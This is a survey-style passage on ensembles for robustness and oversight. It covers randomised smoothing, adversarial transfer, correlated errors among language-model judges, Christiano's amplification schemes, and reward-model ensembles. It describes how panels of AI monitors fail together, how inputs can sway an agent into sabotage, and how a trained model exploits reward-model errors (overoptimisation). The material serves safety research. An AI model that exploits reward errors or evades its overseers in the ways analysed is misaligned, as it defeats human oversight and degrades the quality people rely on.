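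Averaging models can enlarge the safe radius if their gradients differ. Suppose two models in a two-class problem each have a margin of 1 in favour of the right class and a margin gradient of length 2, so each is safe within a radius of 0.5. If their gradients are perpendicular everywhere nearby, the averaged gradient has a length of only 1.41 and the average is safe within 0.71. It is hard to prove that the gradients stay perpendicular throughout the region, and measuring them only at the image is not enough.

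Randomised smoothing avoids the need to analyse gradients. It adds random noise to many copies of the image and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the classifier gives that label with a probability of at least $p > 1/2$, the label cannot change within an L2 distance of

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In practice the defender estimates $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. With $\sigma = 0.25$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a probability of 90% gives a radius of 0.32 and a probability of 99% gives 0.58. Replacing the classifier with an ensemble enlarges the radius if averaging makes the answers steadier under noise.

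These radii are small compared with the perturbations used in transfer attacks. On an image with 150,528 pixel values, a change of 8/255 in every value has an L2 length of 12.2, about 20 times the radius of 0.58. That radius guarantees safety only against changes of up to about 0.4/255 in every value.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

In recent tests, how well adversarially trained networks resisted transferred attacks depended heavily on the attacker's surrogates. In the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues, ensemble attacks with ordinary surrogates failed more than half the time against an adversarially trained network. Awad and colleagues found in 2025 that adversarially trained surrogates are much more effective against such networks. When the surrogates and victims were both adversarially trained transformers, the victims' accuracy fell to 12.0%. PubDef trains against attacks from both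 ordinary and robust surrogates, so it might resist these stronger attacks better, but Awad and colleagues did not test it.

They conclude that an evaluation should measure both how well a model resists attacks and how well examples made on it transfer to other models, because a robust model becomes a useful surrogate once its developers publish it. For example, in the opening round of the 2017 competition, an Inception-ResNet v2 from Tramèr and colleagues (2017) came first among 70 defences, with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers then released it, and most of the final defences built on it, including the one with the best worst-case score. The winning attack team also used it as one of its surrogates.

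## Groups of models as judges and overseers

AI safety researchers also rely on groups of models, mostly language models that check other models' work. People can't read everything that a capable system writes, and some of it may be too hard for them to judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose iterated amplification, which splits a task that is too hard to judge directly into easier problems and combines their solutions into a training signal.

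A long chain of judgements also creates more chances for error. If a result depends on ten decisions and each has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance that at least one is bad is almost 10%. Paul Christiano, that paper's first author, distinguishes two ways a group might be safer than its members. Reliability amplification makes rare failures rarer, and security amplification makes the inputs that cause failure harder to find.

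### Making rare failures rarer

In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines an agent that turns destructive on one day in a million, and asks how several such agents could form a group that does so on one day in a billion. He proposes that three agents discuss a decision, each suggest an action, and then vote for the suggestions they approve of.

If each of three agents goes wrong independently with probability $p$, at least two go wrong with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. When $p$ is 1%, this is 0.03%, but the probability that exactly one goes wrong is nearly 3%. In that case, picking one of the three suggestions at random would choose the bad one a third of the time, which brings the failure rate back to about 1%. The scheme therefore helps only if the good agents can recognise good suggestions better than chance. It also needs agents of similar ability, because a much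 more capable bad agent could sway the others.

The calculation requires $p$ to be small on every input, not just on average. The table compares three agents that differ only in how their failures are distributed across inputs.

| How often one agent fails | Average for one agent | Average for a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time on every input | 1% | 0.03% |
| Always on 1% of inputs, never on the rest | 1% | 1% |
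| 60% of the time on 1% of inputs, never on the rest | 0.6% | 0.65% |

An adversarial example that works on every copy belongs in the second row. Shared failures limit a vote among image classifiers in the same way.

The AI safety textbook by CeSIA, a French research centre, suggests having three instances of one language model analyse a patient's symptoms independently. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows that this may achieve little. The researchers asked small language models questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Most of the error was in a model's average error on each question, and the errors that remained after subtracting this average were almost uncorrelated. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, and 30 answers were typically equivalent to only 1.08 independent ones.

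### Making bad inputs harder to find

Christiano uses the term "attack" for an input that reliably makes an agent stop cooperating. For example, a clever argument might persuade someone to sabotage a project. Showing it to ten copies of that person would not help, because it would persuade all of them. He proposes splitting the input so that no copy sees the whole argument.

He measures the complexity of a query $Q$ as $k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$, where $\mu(Q)$ is the probability that a person would produce $Q$ when asked for a random query. Part of a query can be simpler than the whole. "When did this happen?" could come up while answering thousands of different questions, so it is much more probable than any one of them. If each query splits into 16 parts, a part has to leave out about five bits of information about the original to be simpler by this measure.

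Suppose the simplest attack on one agent has complexity $k_A$, and the group can split everything into parts simpler than $k_A$. Every part is then safe, so an attack on the group has to be more complex than $k_A$. Repeating the process with groups made of groups should raise this minimum further. Christiano would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random queries contain no attack on a careful person, but he would not feel safe assuming the same of $10^{30}$ queries.

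This argument assumes that every part is harmless to whichever agent receives it, but not that the agents fail independently. An attack that still works after the query is split would violate that assumption of harmlessness. Splitting also reduces ability, since a translator who never sees a whole sentence translates it worse. Christiano adds that a group of cooperative agents may not itself be cooperative, and he later wrote that his original procedure for splitting queries could not work on its own.

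### How often language models make the same mistake

Using models from different developers might make failures more independent without any splitting. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from 349 models on a public Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on another called Helm. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% on Helm. Random wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

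More accurate models agreed more in their errors. In the researchers' regression on Helm, agreement was 13.5 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and 2.2 points higher when they came from the same company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the two effects were 5.0 and 6.6 points.

The rate at which two models agree when both are wrong doesn't show how often both are wrong. If two models each miss ten questions out of 100, but only one question is missed by both and they give the same wrong answer to it, their agreement is 100% even though they seldom fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides the number of identical wrong answers by the number of questions that at least one model gets wrong, which gives one in 19, or about 5%.

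Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that corrects for accuracy,

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}},$$

where $c_{obs}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{exp}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time on questions with four options would agree on 81.3% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, $\kappa$ is 0.46. The full measure uses the models' probabilities for each option instead of only their final answers.

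Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

Judges also favored models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B gave the smaller Qwen2.5-7B a score of 71% and Llama-3.1-70B a score of 67%, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions Qwen2.5-7B was 41% accurate and Llama-3.1-70B was 51% accurate. For all nine judges tested, scores rose with similarity to the judge, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged.

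Some shared mistakes come from errors in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and traced some of the agreement to flawed questions. Such flaws could produce part of the trend with capability, because they make up a larger share of the recorded errors as models improve. But they don't explain everything. In the test with numerical estimates, removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average error by only about 5%.

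### What a panel of judges is worth

The formula that converts dependent surrogates into an equivalent number of independent ones also applies to judges, with $r$ as the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

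The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But identifying the best member requires correct answers, which a user may not have, and people disagree on many of the pairs. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that a panel of 21 judges, equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, outperformed every member. A panel can therefore still be useful when its effective number of judges is low.

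*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included recent models. Its judges chose the better response in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a set with known preferences.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Independent judges they are worth | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
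| Six frontier models and the five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

On RewardBench, the three strongest judges had the most correlated errors but still gave the most accurate vote. According to the paper's introduction, the mixed panel voted most accurately, which is true on a second dataset, about safety, but not on RewardBench.

Wrong reference labels could explain much of the 0.56 correlation. If 5% of the labels were wrong and three judges made independent errors on 3% of the pairs, each judge would appear 92% accurate and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.59. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of random label errors and found it small, but only for the weaker judges, whose own mistakes far outnumber the wrong labels. There is no evidence that RewardBench has so many wrong labels, but even a small share of them can greatly raise the measured correlation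 when judges are seldom wrong.

Correlations also vary with the task, so a defender would have to measure them on the task the panel will perform. Claude and Gemini models were the most correlated pair in Kohli's main test, at 0.60. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which scored ten models on 62 tasks, Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.12, while most of the other models averaged 0.90 with one another.

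### Reward models under optimisation

In all these tests, nobody had optimised the questions to fool the judges. A reward model's task is harder because a language model is optimised against it. Developers train the reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The language model may learn to exploit errors in the scores, and past some point its responses get worse while their scores keep rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) rates the risk of such exploitation as high in this kind of training, though it calls its ratings subjective.

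Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether five reward models are harder to exploit than one. A much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, stood in for human judgement. It labelled the training data and scored the final responses. In some tests the researchers reversed 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement among people. They combined the five scores $R_1, \dots, R_5$ in three ways:

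- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance.

Suppose the five models score one response 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another 1.5. The mean ranks the first response higher, by 2 to 1.5. The lowest score ranks the second higher, and so does the third rule, which with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives the first response 0. If all five models overrate a response equally, none of the rules can correct the error.

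In the simpler test, the language model wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and the ensemble picked the one it scored highest, much as a query attack keeps whichever random change works. All three rules improved the final quality over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones (the abstract says 70%). With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious rules did not.

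Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights to raise the reward. The cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered quality. These results support using ensembles, but the experiment measured quality with the larger reward model. If that model shares a flaw with the five, the experiment counts the flaw as good quality.

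### Differences in pretraining and in fine-tuning

The five reward models started from the same pretrained language model and used the same preference data. They differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and in the order of the training data. As with virtual surrogates made from one network, averaging them can reduce errors caused by randomness in the last stage of training, but not errors they share from earlier stages. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three output layers did about as well as three separate models, which suggests that much of the benefit of an ensemble comes from fairly shallow differences between its members.

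In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models pretrained with different seeds outperformed ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But even the separately pretrained models shared some errors that the system being trained could exploit. Studies of judges have mostly found similar results. The table gives the correlation between errors.

| Study | Closely related judges | Different models |
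|---|---|---|
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 0.91 (two answers from one model) | 0.59 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 (same family) | 0.34 |
| Kohli | 0.44 (same developer) | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 0.36–0.39 (same model, trained with two seeds) | 0.24 |

Using different models had a small advantage in Kohli's test and a disadvantage in a comparison by Hossain and colleagues. Even at a correlation of 0.24 between judges, a group of any size is worth no more than about four independent judges.

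These figures probably understate how often judges would fail together on a text written to mislead them. On untargeted adversarial images optimised against four classifiers, the correct label received at most one vote in five, far fewer than it would on ordinary photographs. The analogy is imperfect, because an attacker can slightly adjust every pixel of an image but has to change text in whole words. The reward-model experiments are more relevant to oversight, and there too the ensemble was more robust to selection among random responses than to continued training.
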